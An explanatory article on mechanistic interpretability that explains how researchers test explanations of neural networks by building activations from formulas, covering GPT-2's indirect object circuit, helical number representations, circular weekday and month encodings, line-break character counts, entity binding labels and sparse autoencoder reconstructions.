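# Building activations from scratch to test explanations of neural networks

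## What it means for an explanation of a network to be sufficient

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how neural networks compute their outputs. Most of this work concerns transformers, the kind of network behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Researchers look at the numbers inside a network while it runs, form a hypothesis about what those numbers represent, and test it. A typical hypothesis might be that a certain group of numbers represents which of two people a sentence mentions twice.

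In a constructive test of an explanation, the researcher calculates what the network's activations should be if the explanation is right, substitutes them for the real ones while the network runs, and checks whether the network behaves as before. If it does, the explanation is sufficient for that behaviour, at least under the conditions of the test. Other tests remove activations or copy them from another run, and they support different conclusions.

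### The parts of a transformer

A language model splits its text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For every token it keeps a running list of numbers, the residual stream. GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model that interpretability researchers still use a great deal, has 12 layers, and each layer adds its output to that list. Leaving out some rescaling steps, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write the work of layer ℓ as

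h(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + Attn(h(ℓ−1)) + MLP(h′(ℓ))

where h(ℓ−1) is the stream coming in and h′(ℓ) is the stream once the attention part has added its share. The final stream is therefore the token's starting vector plus everything the layers have added since. An activation is the vector of numbers at any one place in this process: the residual stream after layer 5 at the fourth token, say, or the output of one component. Later layers do the same arithmetic on whatever vector stands there, so a researcher can overwrite an activation in the middle of a run and watch what follows.

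The attention part consists of heads, 12 per layer in GPT-2 small, which move information between tokens. At each token, a head computes a query vector, compares it with the key vectors at that token and every earlier one, and turns the match scores into weights that sum to 1. It then uses these weights to mix information from those tokens and adds the result to the stream. A head "attends" to a word when that word's weight is large. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) works on one token at a time. It multiplies the stream by a matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function to each resulting number, and multiplies by a second matrix to return to the original size. The numbers between the two multiplications are the neurons.

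Single neurons often respond to several unrelated things, so researchers have turned to features. A feature is a property of the input that the model is said to represent, often as a direction in activation space. In this view, an activation is roughly a sum of directions, each multiplied by how strongly its property is present. A trained sparse autoencoder (SAE) rewrites an activation as a sum of a few such directions plus an error. Barez and colleagues' definition of a feature includes a causal requirement that strengthening or weakening it changes the model's behaviour. They caution that a direction that meets this requirement may be only one of several ways the model stores the same property.

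At the last token, the model turns the final stream into a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The right continuation of "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" is "Mary", the indirect object. The usual measure of success is the logit difference, which is Mary's score minus John's. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, measured an average difference of 3.56 for GPT-2 small over 100,000 sentences of this type, with the right name ahead of the wrong one 99.3% of the time. A difference of 3.56 makes "Mary" about 35 times as probable as "John", but another word can still score higher than both. In *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026), GPT-2 small produced exactly the right next word in 79.7% of cases.

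Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, prefer the logit difference to other measures. Anything that raises both names' logits equally cancels out, and the contributions of different components add up almost linearly. But the difference also grows when John's logit falls, so an intervention that only damages a model which had favoured "John" can look like a repair.

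### Why a readable property may go unused

The easiest way to find out what an activation represents is to train a probe, a small classifier that takes the activation and predicts some property, such as the tense of the main verb. If the probe does well on fresh examples, the activation contains information about the property. But this doesn't show that the model uses the information, which *Probing Classifiers* (2021), a review of the method, treats as one of probing's main shortcomings. Later layers may ignore it. The probe may also rely on something else that correlates with the property. For example, *Beyond Decodability* (2026) points out that a probe for grammatical category may depend on word identity.

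Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) showed this with a control experiment in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*. They trained models to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using only sentences in the past tense, so tense could not help with the task. Probes still recovered tense from the models' sentence vectors about 80% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The probes did about as well on models trained on sentences with mixed tenses. Much of the information came from the ready-made word vectors the models started with. In models that started from random word vectors, accuracy on tense fell to between 60% and 63%.

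Probe accuracy and causal effect can mismatch in both directions within one network. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, trained a vision transformer to count black shapes in an image. In the final layers, probes could read the count from the image patches containing shapes with over 90% accuracy, yet replacing those patches' activations with ones from an image with a different count did not change the answer. In the middle layers, probes did poorly on the same patches, but replacing their activations did change the answer, for example from 1 to 2. So a failed probe is also weak evidence about whether the activations affect the answer.

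In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) took a probe that detects truthfulness in a larger language model, Google's Gemma-2-9B, and broke the probe's direction down into SAE features. Removing 16 features that rank high both in the probe and in a measure of the output's sensitivity flipped 13% of the model's true-or-false answers. Removing features that rank high only in the probe flipped 6%, and removing random ones flipped 1%. When they chose the features on one half of the data and tested them on the other, the gap between the first two groups narrowed to 12% against 8.5%, so the features the probe weights and the features the model uses overlap somewhat.

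*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) places association and intervention on different rungs of a ladder. A probe tests for association, which is whether the activations go together with a property. Testing whether the network uses that information requires an intervention, which means changing the activation and looking at the output.

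There are four ways to do that:

- **Remove it.** Ablation replaces a part's activation with zeros, an average, or a value from an unrelated input.
- **Copy it.** Activation patching takes an activation from one run, the donor, and puts it into another, the recipient.
- **Resample it.** Causal scrubbing swaps activations among inputs that are alike under the hypothesis, everywhere at once. If the hypothesis is right, the behaviour should survive.
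- **Build it.** A constructive test computes the new vector, the built activation, from the hypothesis. A copied vector brings along whatever else the donor run had put there, and a built one does not.

### Necessary and sufficient

A part of a network is sufficient for a behaviour if supplying it alone reproduces the behaviour, and necessary if removing it destroys the behaviour. Either claim is incomplete without the task, the set of inputs and the baseline, which is the state of everything the researcher has switched off or left broken.

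Logic gates illustrate the difference. An OR gate's output is on whenever component A or component B is on, and networks can easily contain one. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) gives the formula 1 − ReLU(1 − x − y), where ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. For inputs of 0 or 1, the result is 0 if both are 0 and 1 otherwise. An AND gate, which needs both inputs on, is ReLU(x + y − 1). We can test A by switching it on in a broken run, where A and B are both off, or by switching it off in an intact run, where both are on.

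| Gate | A switched on in the broken run | A switched off in the intact run | Verdict on A |
|---|---|---|---|
| OR | Output comes back | Output stays, because B is still on | Sufficient, not necessary |
| AND | Output stays off, because B is still off | Output disappears | Necessary, not sufficient |

The same holds for B. A researcher who only removes components one at a time will therefore miss both inputs of an OR gate, and one who only restores them one at a time will miss both inputs of an AND gate. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that restoring and removing are different experiments, and that neither is simply the reverse of the other.

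Whether a component counts as necessary or sufficient also depends on the inputs and the baseline. On inputs where A is on and B is off to begin with, A is necessary even under an OR gate. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate the effect of the baseline with a hypothetical circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". One head carries "Nobel" forward to the position of "Peace", and a neuron there raises "Prize" when it receives both words. If the broken prompt is two random words, restoring the head's output alone doesn't recover "Prize", since "Peace" is still missing. But if the broken prompt changes only "Nobel", restoring the same head's output is enough.

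Many components each raise the right answer's score a little instead of acting as switches, and their effects add together. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) calls this arrangement an ADDER gate and proves that restoring components and removing them can each find all of its inputs. Because each contribution is partial, researchers need a numerical measure rather than a yes-or-no test.

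### The recovered fraction

The usual number is the share of the gap between a broken run and an intact run that an intervention closes:

recovered fraction = (intervened − broken) / (intact − broken)

If the logit difference is 3.0 in the intact model, −1.0 in the broken run, and 2.0 after the intervention, then the intervention has closed 3.0 of the 4.0 gap, and the recovered fraction is 0.75. For tools that reconstruct activations, such as SAEs, Barez and colleagues give the same ratio with the model's prediction error instead of the logit difference.

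The fraction can be below 0 or above 1. In this example, an intervened score of 3.5 would give 1.125, and a score of −1.4 would give −0.1. The fraction is also unstable when the broken score is close to the intact score. With an intact score of 3.0 and a broken score of 2.8, a change of 0.1 in the intervened score changes the fraction by 0.5.

The choice of "broken" baseline matters even when the resulting fraction looks reasonable. If the intact score is 3.0 and the intervened score is 2.0, the fraction is 0.67 with a broken score of 0, but 0.5 with a broken score of 1.0. In a real experiment, changing the baseline usually changes the intervened score too, because the baseline supplies the activations for the rest of the run. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, found that published scores of this kind are highly sensitive to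 small changes in how researchers ablate. For the indirect object task, the usual score divides the logit difference after ablation by that of the full model, which assumes that a broken model scores zero.

How the input is broken also determines what the test can detect. Changing the second "John" in the example to "Mary" makes "John" the right answer, so the logit difference turns negative, but the sentence still repeats a name. A component that registers only that a name repeats has the same activation in both runs, so copying activations between them can't reveal it. Using three unrelated names ("When Alice and Bob went to the store, Charlie gave a drink to") also removes the repetition.

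Wang and colleagues used the average activation over sentences with three random names as their baseline. They avoided zeros because zero is an arbitrary value, and later components may depend on receiving something near the average. An average over the task's own sentences would have preserved the information that a name is repeated, since every one of those sentences repeats a name.

### The indirect object circuit in GPT-2 small

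A person could solve the task by finding the names, dropping the one that occurs twice, and answering with the one that remains. Wang and colleagues proposed that GPT-2 small does much the same with 26 of its 144 attention heads. A set of components and connections proposed to carry out a behaviour is called a circuit. Wang and colleagues tested their circuit mostly by ablating the heads outside it. The table lists the heads by layer and number, counting from zero, so 9.6 is head 6 in layer 9.

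| Class | Heads | Role in the example sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicate token heads | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | At the second "John", attend to the first and signal its position |
| Previous token heads | 2.2, 4.11 | At "went", record that "John" came just before |
| Induction heads | 5.8, 5.9 and two others | At the second "John", attend to "went" and so also signal the repetition |
| S-inhibition heads (S for subject) | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | Bring the signal to the final "to" and turn the name movers' attention away from "John" |
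| Name mover heads | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | At the final "to", attend to "Mary" and raise its score |
| Negative name mover heads | 10.7, 11.10 | Lower the score of the name they attend to |
| Backup name mover heads | Two in layer 9 (9.0, 9.7), four in layer 10 (10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10) and two in layer 11 (11.2, 11.9) | Make up for the name movers when those are missing |

The S-inhibition heads are the most informative case because the researchers examined what their signal contains as well as where it is. They separated the identity of the repeated name from the position where it first appeared, then copied in the heads' outputs from altered sentences in which one or both were wrong. The resulting logit difference was close to 2.31 × position + 0.99 × name, where position is 1 if correct and −1 if reversed, and name is 1 if correct, 0 if unrelated and −1 if swapped. The average error was 7%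 of the normal logit difference. Position therefore has more than twice the weight of the name, which is not what one would expect from the three-step recipe.

The name movers and the backup heads together act as an OR gate, or something close to one. If we remove the name movers, the backup heads largely compensate, so a test of necessity understates how important the name movers are. The negative heads can distort the recovered fraction, because a proposed circuit that leaves them out can score above 1, as if it did the task better than the whole model.

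Wang and colleagues left the MLPs running in all their main experiments. When they removed MLPs one at a time, only removing the first seriously hurt performance. When they removed every MLP after the first together, the model could no longer do the task. Any claim that the 26 heads are sufficient therefore applies to a model whose MLPs still work.

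## Building activations from a formula

Wang and colleagues worked out what the S-inhibition heads send by copying the heads' outputs from altered sentences. But a copied activation contains everything present at that place in the run it came from, including things the researcher has not thought of.

If we copy the residual stream at "47" from a run on "47+35=" into a run on "12+35=" and the model answers 82, the copied vector must contain the number 47 in some form. It may also contain the number's last digit as a separate item, its spelling, or facts that the model associates with it. Any of these might have helped produce the answer, and the copy would have succeeded regardless of which ones did.

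A built activation contains only what the researcher put into it. We write down a formula for the vector that represents a number, compute it for 47, and insert the result into the model. If the model still answers 82, the formula captures enough for the later layers to do this task. A failure is harder to interpret, because the formula may be wrong, or it may be right about numbers but omit something unrelated that the later layers need to work normally, which makes the built vector off-distribution.

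### The procedure

A test of this kind has five steps:

1. State the form: write the activation as a function of the property, with some free parameters.
2. Fit the free parameters to real activations.
3. Insert the built activation into a run on a different input and measure the behaviour.
4. Do the same with the real activation, and with rival formulas that have as many free parameters.
5. Repeat the test on cases that played no part in the fit.

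The real activation sets the upper limit on how well the built one can perform. Competing formulas need to be the same size because a large enough formula can reproduce any set of activations. For example, a formula with one free vector for every number from 0 to 99 would be a list of the real activations, and inserting its output would be the same as copying them.

Researchers also have to decide how much of the activation to overwrite. Suppose h is the recipient's activation and g(x) is the formula's value when the property is x. Researchers can replace all of h with g(new), or they can insert h − g(old) + g(new), which changes one component and keeps the rest of h.

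Replacing all of h is a more demanding test than editing part of it, because the formula has to supply everything that later layers need from h. In a partial edit, the rest of h may supply information that the hypothesis doesn't mention, so an incomplete hypothesis can pass. The rest may also encode the old value and counteract the edit, so a correct hypothesis can fail. A compromise is to replace the rest with its average over many inputs, which removes this other encoding of the old value but keeps the activation roughly typical.

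### Numbers as a helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark (*Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, 2025) carried out a whole replacement on addition problems with two numbers from 0 to 99. They studied three models and concentrated on GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, because its MLPs are simpler than those of newer models. GPT-J solves 80.5% of the problems.

To find a form for the formula, they ran GPT-J on the numbers from 0 to 360 and applied a Fourier transform to the activations after the first layer, which picks out patterns that repeat at regular intervals as the number grows. The activations had strong cycles with periods of 2, 5 and 10, which makes sense in a decimal system. Period 2 separates odd numbers from even ones, and period 10 tracks the last digit. They also found a roughly straight trend from 0 to 99, with a jump at 100. They added a period of 100, partly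 because its cycle was large and partly because we count in tens. The choice of periods was somewhat fragile at this stage, since the period-2 cycle disappeared when they analysed 361 numbers instead of 360. The evidence for including that period therefore comes from the later interventions.

Their formula for the activation at the number a is

activation(a) = C · B(a)

B(a) = [a, cos(2πa/2), sin(2πa/2), cos(2πa/5), sin(2πa/5), cos(2πa/10), sin(2πa/10), cos(2πa/100), sin(2πa/100)]

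Each cosine and sine pair goes round a circle and returns to its starting point after 2, 5, 10 or 100 steps. The first entry grows steadily. A circle combined with a steady climb is a helix, and Kantamneni and Tegmark also call this version, with four circles and one line, a helix. For 47, the nine entries are approximately 47, −1, 0, −0.81, 0.59, −0.31, −0.95, −0.98 and 0.19. The third entry is zero for every whole number, so only eight entries vary.

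C is a matrix with nine columns, each a direction in GPT-J's 4,096-dimensional activation space. Kantamneni and Tegmark estimated it separately for each layer. They compressed the real activations to 100 dimensions with principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. They then used linear regression to find the nine columns that best reproduce the compressed activations, and mapped the result back to 4,096 dimensions.

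So the activation is not built entirely from scratch. The hypothesis supplies its shape, the nine functions of a, but the directions in which that shape lies come from the real activations, and nobody could have guessed them in advance. A token receives information only from earlier tokens, so the activation at the first number does not depend on the second. This leaves only 100 different activations to reproduce at each layer, one per number, and the formula has to reproduce them using nine shared directions.

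To test the activation built for 47, for example, they ran the model on "12+35=" and replaced the whole activation at 12 with the built one. They measured how much the score (logit) of 82, the answer to "47+35=", rose compared with the unaltered "12+35=" run, averaged over 100 pairs of problems that the model can solve. They call this a logit difference, but it doesn't subtract the score of a wrong answer, so an intervention that raised the scores of all numbers equally would also do well.

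Kantamneni and Tegmark compared the formula with three alternatives. The circle is the same formula without the straight line. The polynomial uses the powers of a from a to a⁹. The PCA version keeps only the part of the real activation for 47 that lies along the nine directions in which the real activations vary most, so it has as many dimensions as the formula. They repeated the comparison on five other tasks. The table shows how much each method raised the right answer's score at its best layer.

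| Task | Real activation | Helix | Circle | PCA | Polynomial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a + b | 8.34 | 7.21 | 6.83 | 6.13 | 3.09 |
| a − 23 | 7.45 | 7.05 | 6.52 | 6.16 | 2.93 |
| a ÷ 5, rounded down | 5.48 | 4.55 | 4.25 | 5.24 | 4.55 |
| a × 1.5 | 7.86 | 5.16 | 4.85 | 6.65 | 4.84 |
| Remainder of a ÷ 2 | 0.98 | 1.11 | 1.12 | 1.00 | 0.88 |
| Solve x − a = 0 | 6.70 | 4.56 | 4.34 | 4.77 | 2.98 |

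On addition, the helix has a recovered fraction of 0.86, compared with 0.74 for PCA and 0.37 for the polynomial. PCA preserves more of the variation in the activations than any other nine directions could, yet the helix preserves more of what the model uses to add. Most of the benefit comes from the circles, since dropping the line lowers the recovered fraction only slightly.

PCA beats the helix on three tasks: dividing by 5, multiplying by 1.5, and solving x − a = 0. The answer to the equation is just a, yet the helix recovers only 0.68 of the effect. On division, the polynomial does exactly as well as the helix, so the helix's circles give no advantage there. Kantamneni and Tegmark conclude that the representation of numbers probably has additional structure that these tasks use. Their formula recovers most of the effect on addition, but it isn't a complete account of how GPT-J represents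 numbers.

On the remainder task, which asks whether a number is odd or even, the helix does better than the real activation, with a recovered fraction of 1.13. This may be because the formula leaves out other information in the real activation that slightly favours wrong answers. But all the effects in that row are small, so a gap of 0.13 is weak evidence for any conclusion.

Kantamneni and Tegmark ran two controls to check that the formula wasn't succeeding just because it was flexible. In the first, they shuffled the numbers before fitting, so that the formula had to place 47 where 12 belongs, for example. The shuffled helix had no causal relevance. It would have worked as well as the proper one if nine functions and a free matrix could fit any set of 100 vectors. In the second, they fitted the matrix C on 80% of the numbers and built activations for the other 20%. The helix and the circle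 still beat PCA. This second control is the closest the experiment comes to building an activation from scratch, because the formula had to predict vectors for numbers not used in the regression.

The method also worked on the second number in the problem and on the two other models, Pythia-6.9B and Llama-3.1-8B. Deleting the helix directions hurt addition about as much as deleting the whole activation, which is consistent with these results.

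### Days of the week as a circle

Kantamneni and Tegmark adapted their test from *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024), which challenged the idea that models represent every concept along a single direction. Its main examples were the days of the week and the months of the year, which several models arrange in order around a circle.

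Engels and colleagues tested the circle with questions such as "Two days from Monday is". They assigned day number d to the point [cos(2πd/7), sin(2πd/7)] and fitted a linear map between those points and the five directions along which the activations at the day's name vary most. To turn Monday into Thursday, they took the average activation over all the questions and moved it, within the plane of the circle, to Thursday's point. This step took only the label from a run containing "Thursday", but they had fitted the map to data that included such runs, so the hypothesis again supplied only the circular shape.

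In the early layers of Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, this had almost as much effect as copying the entire activation from a run with the other day, and usually more than copying the five main directions. The second comparison is not quite fair, because Engels and colleagues replaced everything outside the circle with its average, but left the rest of the recipient's activation in place when they copied the five directions. The circle may have had more effect partly because the rest of the activation no longer conflicted with it.

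The later stages of the network matter as well, because a model can represent the days in a circle without being able to do the task. GPT-2 also arranges the days in a circle, but it answered only 8 of the 49 questions correctly, about what guessing would give.

Engels and colleagues also built activations at points that don't correspond to any day, covering a grid from the centre of the circle out to twice its radius. Mistral's answer depended mostly on the angle. But the model can only answer with one of seven days, so a map of its answers would divide into sectors whether or not the points between days mean anything. They also found that "very late on Monday" shifts the activation slightly towards Tuesday, which is some evidence that the circle is continuous, with Monday evening somewhere between Monday and Tuesday.

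Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, tested the points between days and found little sign that the model uses them. They drew a smooth closed curve through the average activations for the seven days in Llama-3.1-8B and moved the activation along it in equal steps at an early layer. Each step had a small effect on later layers near a day and a large effect between days, like a switch with seven positions. They then used prompts such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around" and moved the activation halfway to the next or previous day, which changed the predicted time by less than 0.02 hours. Moving it the same distance in a direction outside the circle, taken from the difference between late and early times, changed the prediction by one to two hours. So Llama encodes the time of day at that token almost entirely in directions outside the circle.

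The days also formed seven separate clusters in ordinary web text after Gupta and colleagues subtracted the effect of the preceding words. They are cautious about the switch-like response because the scores of the weekday names account for much of it, and because nobody yet knows how reliably a low response to small changes indicates that an activation is normal.

A successful built activation is only limited evidence for a particular shape. With seven days, the test checks seven points, and any curve through them would pass. The helix has stronger support because its predicted activations for left-out numbers were close enough to the real ones to work. But Kantamneni and Tegmark patched only whole numbers, so their results don't show that the point for 47.5 represents anything in the model.

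### From representation to algorithm

When we insert a built activation at "47", the rest of the network still adds the numbers by whatever method it normally uses. The test shows that this method can take a helix as input, but several different methods could do that.

Kantamneni and Tegmark propose the "Clock" algorithm, which other researchers had earlier found in small transformers trained on modular addition. The name comes from adding hours on a clock face, where we start at the first number and turn the hand by the second. On the circle with period 10, 47 is at 7 tenths of a turn and 35 at 5 tenths. Together they make 12 tenths, which is the same position as 2 tenths, so the answer ends in 2. The period-100 circle puts the answer at 82 hundredths. In GPT-J, the proposed steps are as follows:

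1. The model represents each number as a helix at its own token.
2. A few attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, move both helices to the last token.
3. The MLPs in layers 14 to 18 combine them into a helix for the sum.
4. The MLPs in layers 19 to 27 convert that helix into scores for the possible answers.

Kantamneni and Tegmark found evidence for the third step by replacing the activation at the last token with a helix built for a + b, again with nine functions. At some layers, this worked better than a PCA copy with 27 dimensions. They also wrote similar formulas for the inputs to the most influential 1% of neurons. Inserting the formulas' values gave about 75% of the performance with the real inputs.

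GPT-J's mistakes also fit the account. More than 70% of the wrong numbers it gives are off by exactly 10. Numbers that differ by 10 have the same position on the circles with periods 2, 5 and 10, so only the period-100 circle and the straight line can distinguish them.

Turning a clock hand by the sum of two angles requires something like the identity cos(x + y) = cos(x)cos(y) − sin(x)sin(y), so the model would have to multiply or find a substitute. Kantamneni and Tegmark could not find this calculation in the network. They also found weaker evidence for a helix of the sum in Llama-3.1-8B, and think that this model probably uses a modified algorithm. Their experiments establish the calculation's inputs and much of its output, but the Clock remains a hypothesis about how the model gets from one to the other.

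Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, offer a rival explanation based on four models, including GPT-J. They argue that the models use a "bag of heuristics", in which many neurons each respond to a simple pattern and raise the scores of the answers that fit it. In Llama3-8B, for example, one neuron responds to subtraction problems whose answer lies between 150 and 180 by raising the scores of numbers in that range. For "226 − 68 =", it raises the scores of 158 and its neighbours. Other neurons raise the scores of other sets of numbers that include 158, and these small increases add up until 158 has the highest score.

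Nikankin and colleagues found that about 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5%, were enough to account for most of Llama3-8B's arithmetic. They assigned 91% of these neurons to a recognisable heuristic, counting a neuron as a match if more than 60% of the relevant problems overlapped. They chose the categories after looking at the neurons. Because of both choices, the 91% is better evidence that the descriptions are apt than that they are complete.

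Both accounts attribute most of the computation to a small share of MLP neurons at the last token. A neuron that responds when both numbers are odd fits either account. In one it is a heuristic, and in the other it reads the period-2 part of two helices. The accounts disagree over whether the neurons carry out one coherent procedure. Nikankin and colleagues regard periodic features as only part of a more complex mechanism. Inserting a helix at "47" can't settle this, because both kinds of mechanism could read it.

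The calendar is a clearer case of a shape that suggests the wrong algorithm. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found that Llama-3.1-8B computes "six months after August" by adding 6 and 8 to get 14, using the same mechanism as for ordinary sums, and then converting 14 into February. The model also arranges the months in a circle, which suggests that it would instead move six steps around the circle. When they copied the relevant part of the activation from "6+8=" into a question about months, the model output February. Copying in the other direction made it output 14, or sometimes 114, and never the name of a month. At the token where the calculation happens, the circle of months appears only in layers 22 to 25, several layers after the answer.

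Feucht and colleagues traced the sums to 28 neurons in a single layer. The neurons fall into groups that each compute the sum for one period, such as 2, 5 or 10. The overall organisation looks like the Clock, but the details look like a collection of specialised neurons. This also shows that a test like that of Engels and colleagues can correctly identify a circle at the name of the month without establishing that the model computes by going round it.

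### Editing a character count

Kantamneni and Tegmark replaced the whole activation, and Engels and colleagues averaged out everything outside the circle. Feucht and colleagues edited only part of the activation and kept the rest. They tried to change the sum in a calendar question from, say, 7 to 6 by setting the position on each circle to the angle that the formula gives for 6. To get the expected answers, they had to make the circles ten times larger than in the original activation. They suggest that the features they edited may not be enough to override the rest of the computation. Enlarging the circles this much also likely puts the activation off-distribution, which makes the success harder to interpret.

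In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) made a gentler edit in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. They studied how the model breaks lines in fixed-width text. It receives only tokens, not an image of the page, so it has to track how many characters it has used since the last line break and determine whether the next word will fit.

They wrapped the same prose to widths from 15 to 150 characters and averaged the residual stream after an early layer for each character count from 1 to 150. The averages form a smooth, twisting curve, and six dimensions capture 95% of its variation. Despite the curve, a linear probe can predict the count almost perfectly (R² = 0.985), so the probe alone might have led them to conclude that the model stores the count along a straight line.

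For the intervention, they used a passage with lines of up to 50 characters in which the next word should be "aluminum". The current line already has 42 characters. A space and the eight letters of "aluminum" would bring it to 51, so the model should start a new line. To make the model treat the line as having c characters, they inserted

a − μ(42) + μ(c)

where a is the real activation and μ(c) is the average activation for count c. They did this at three neighbouring layers and at the last two tokens, giving the earlier token a count six lower so that the two remained consistent. They tried it with the full averages and again with only the six-dimensional part. The six dimensions were sufficient to change whether the model broke the line.

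The vector μ(c) is an average of real activations, so it is partway between a copied activation and a built one. Averaging removes properties unrelated to the count, such as the subject of the text, but keeps those that tend to vary with it, such as the number of words so far in the line. The experiment tests the hypothesis that the model stores the count as a separate component that we can subtract and replace in any context. This hypothesis doesn't depend on the exact shape of the curve. The version with six dimensions is a stricter test because it leaves less room for other properties that vary with the count. Gurnee and colleagues also deleted these six dimensions, which made the model's predictions much worse only where the next token was a line break.

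*Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (Todd, Haklay et al., 2026) found a similar curve in Llama-3.1-8B. The model's average activations vary almost entirely within three dimensions, where they form a rough helix. The activations for individual tokens scatter around this curve, and an ideal helix accounts for 69% of their variation. Todd and colleagues asked whether the model would make fewer mistakes if its activations followed the formula more closely.

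The researchers trained a small set of additional weights to move the activations towards the ideal helix, without training on correct line breaks. The average error fell from 13.5 characters to 7.3. The same approach with circles instead of a helix raised accuracy on questions about months from 36.3% to 73.3%. When they assigned the numbers to the wrong places on the circles, accuracy fell to 10.2%, so the improvement depended on the correct arrangement, not just a neater one.

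Then they copied only the improved coordinates from the trained model into the original one. This reduced the line-breaking error only from 13.5 to 12.9 characters and raised accuracy on months only from 36.3% to 37.3%. For months, they recovered most of the improvement by copying the 16 directions in which the two models differed most, so the training had changed something that the formula doesn't cover.

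Kantamneni and Tegmark used only addition problems that GPT-J already solves, whereas Todd and colleagues included questions that the model gets wrong. On those questions, the imprecision of the coordinates explained very little of the error. This shows that being able to control a behaviour through a formula's coordinates is different from being able to correct it. The result is consistent with the edits by Gurnee and colleagues, which showed that changing the count changes the decision.

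### Building vectors that link names to countries

Numbers, days and character counts have a natural order, which suggests what shape to look for. Links between entities in a text have no obvious shape, but Feng and Steinhardt had earlier tested a formula for how models represent them, in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?* (2023). For example, a model is given a text in which Alice lives in the capital of France and Bob lives in the capital of Thailand, and it must output the city where Bob lives. To do this, it must somehow record that Bob goes with Thailand and Alice with France.

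They proposed that the model attaches a matching label to both members of a pair, and that the label is a vector which the model adds to the activation:

activation of a person = person vector + label vector

activation of a country = country vector + label vector

The label depends on whether the pair comes first or second, and not on who or what is in it. To answer a question about Bob, the model looks for the country with Bob's label. (The two members of a pair need not carry the same vector, as long as the model treats them as matching.)

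The formula implies that the second country's activation minus the first's should contain the difference between their labels plus a difference between the countries. The difference between countries averages out over many texts with different countries. Feng and Steinhardt estimated the label difference from 500 samples in LLaMA-30b. They added it to the first country's activation and subtracted it from the second's, which should swap the labels without changing the countries. They did the same with the people, and then with both at once. The table shows how often the model still gave the original answer.

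| Edit | Asked about the first person | Asked about the second person |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Swap the countries' labels | 0.00 | 0.03 |
| Swap the people's labels | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Swap both | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| Random vectors of the same size, countries | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| Random vectors of the same size, people | 0.98 | 1.00 |

An accuracy near 0 means that the model consistently gave the other person's answer. If the edit had only damaged the activations, the model would have guessed between the two countries, with an accuracy near 0.5. Swapping both sets of labels restores the original pairs, as the formula predicts, even though it makes twice as many changes to the activations. Together with the random vectors, these results make it hard to attribute the effect to damage, and few partial edits can be tested against such a clear prediction.

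The label differences so far were averages from real runs, but Feng and Steinhardt also built labels that no run had produced. In a smaller model, LLaMA-13b, they first erased the distinction between the two pairs, which reduced accuracy to chance. They then gave each pair a new label, made by combining two measured label differences in various proportions, including negative ones. Accuracy was high again as long as the two new labels were far enough apart. When the labels were close together, the model was right about half the time, as if it could not tell the pairs apart. These in-between vectors worked, unlike the points between days of the week, presumably because a label has no meaning of its own and only has to differ from the others.

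Labels also transferred between tasks. In texts with three people and three countries, where guessing gives an accuracy of 0.33, labels measured on the same task gave 0.88. Labels from a task about coloured shapes gave 0.71 and labels from one about fruits gave 0.80, while random vectors gave 0.31. Labels from short biographies gave only 0.47. Feng and Steinhardt also found a question-answering task in which the model links items by a different mechanism, so the formula holds for a family of tasks but not for every task that requires linking items.

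## Building activations from learned features

The formulas so far all started from a guess about shape or structure, but nobody has such a guess for most of what a language model represents. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) offers a general formula. It learns a long list of feature directions from the model's activations. We can then build an activation by picking features from the list, giving each a strength, and adding them up.

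### Running the model on a reconstruction

An SAE works in two steps. Its encoder turns an activation a into a list of strengths f, one per feature and most of them zero. Its decoder multiplies each feature's direction d by its strength and adds the results to a constant vector b, which acts much like an average activation:

f = ReLU(W(a − b) + c)

â = b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₘdₘ

Training adjusts W, b, c and the directions so that the reconstruction â stays close to a while few features are active. There are usually many more features than the activation has dimensions. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues trained SAEs with 73,728 features on activations from Google's Gemma-2-2B, which have 2,304 dimensions, and aimed for between 80 and 320 active features at a time.

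The error, e = a − â, is the part of the activation that the features miss. Putting â + e back into the model changes nothing, but inserting â alone removes the error, so the behaviour survives only if the features capture the information it depends on. This tests whether the feature list as a whole is sufficient. It is a weaker test than the one for the helix, because the feature strengths come from the real activation on the same input. It also doesn't show that anyone understands the features. Showing that would require something like predicting the strengths from written descriptions.

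Reconstructions are usually scored by the recovered fraction for the model's prediction error. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) sets 0% at an SAE that always outputs zeros and 100% at a perfect reconstruction. Zeros are a very weak baseline. If the prediction error is 3.0 in the intact model, 11.0 with zeros and 3.4 with the reconstruction, the recovered fraction is 95%, but the increase from 3.0 to 3.4 could still be a serious loss of ability. *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) cites a finding by Gao and colleagues that running a model on reconstructions can do as much damage as cutting its training compute to 10%.

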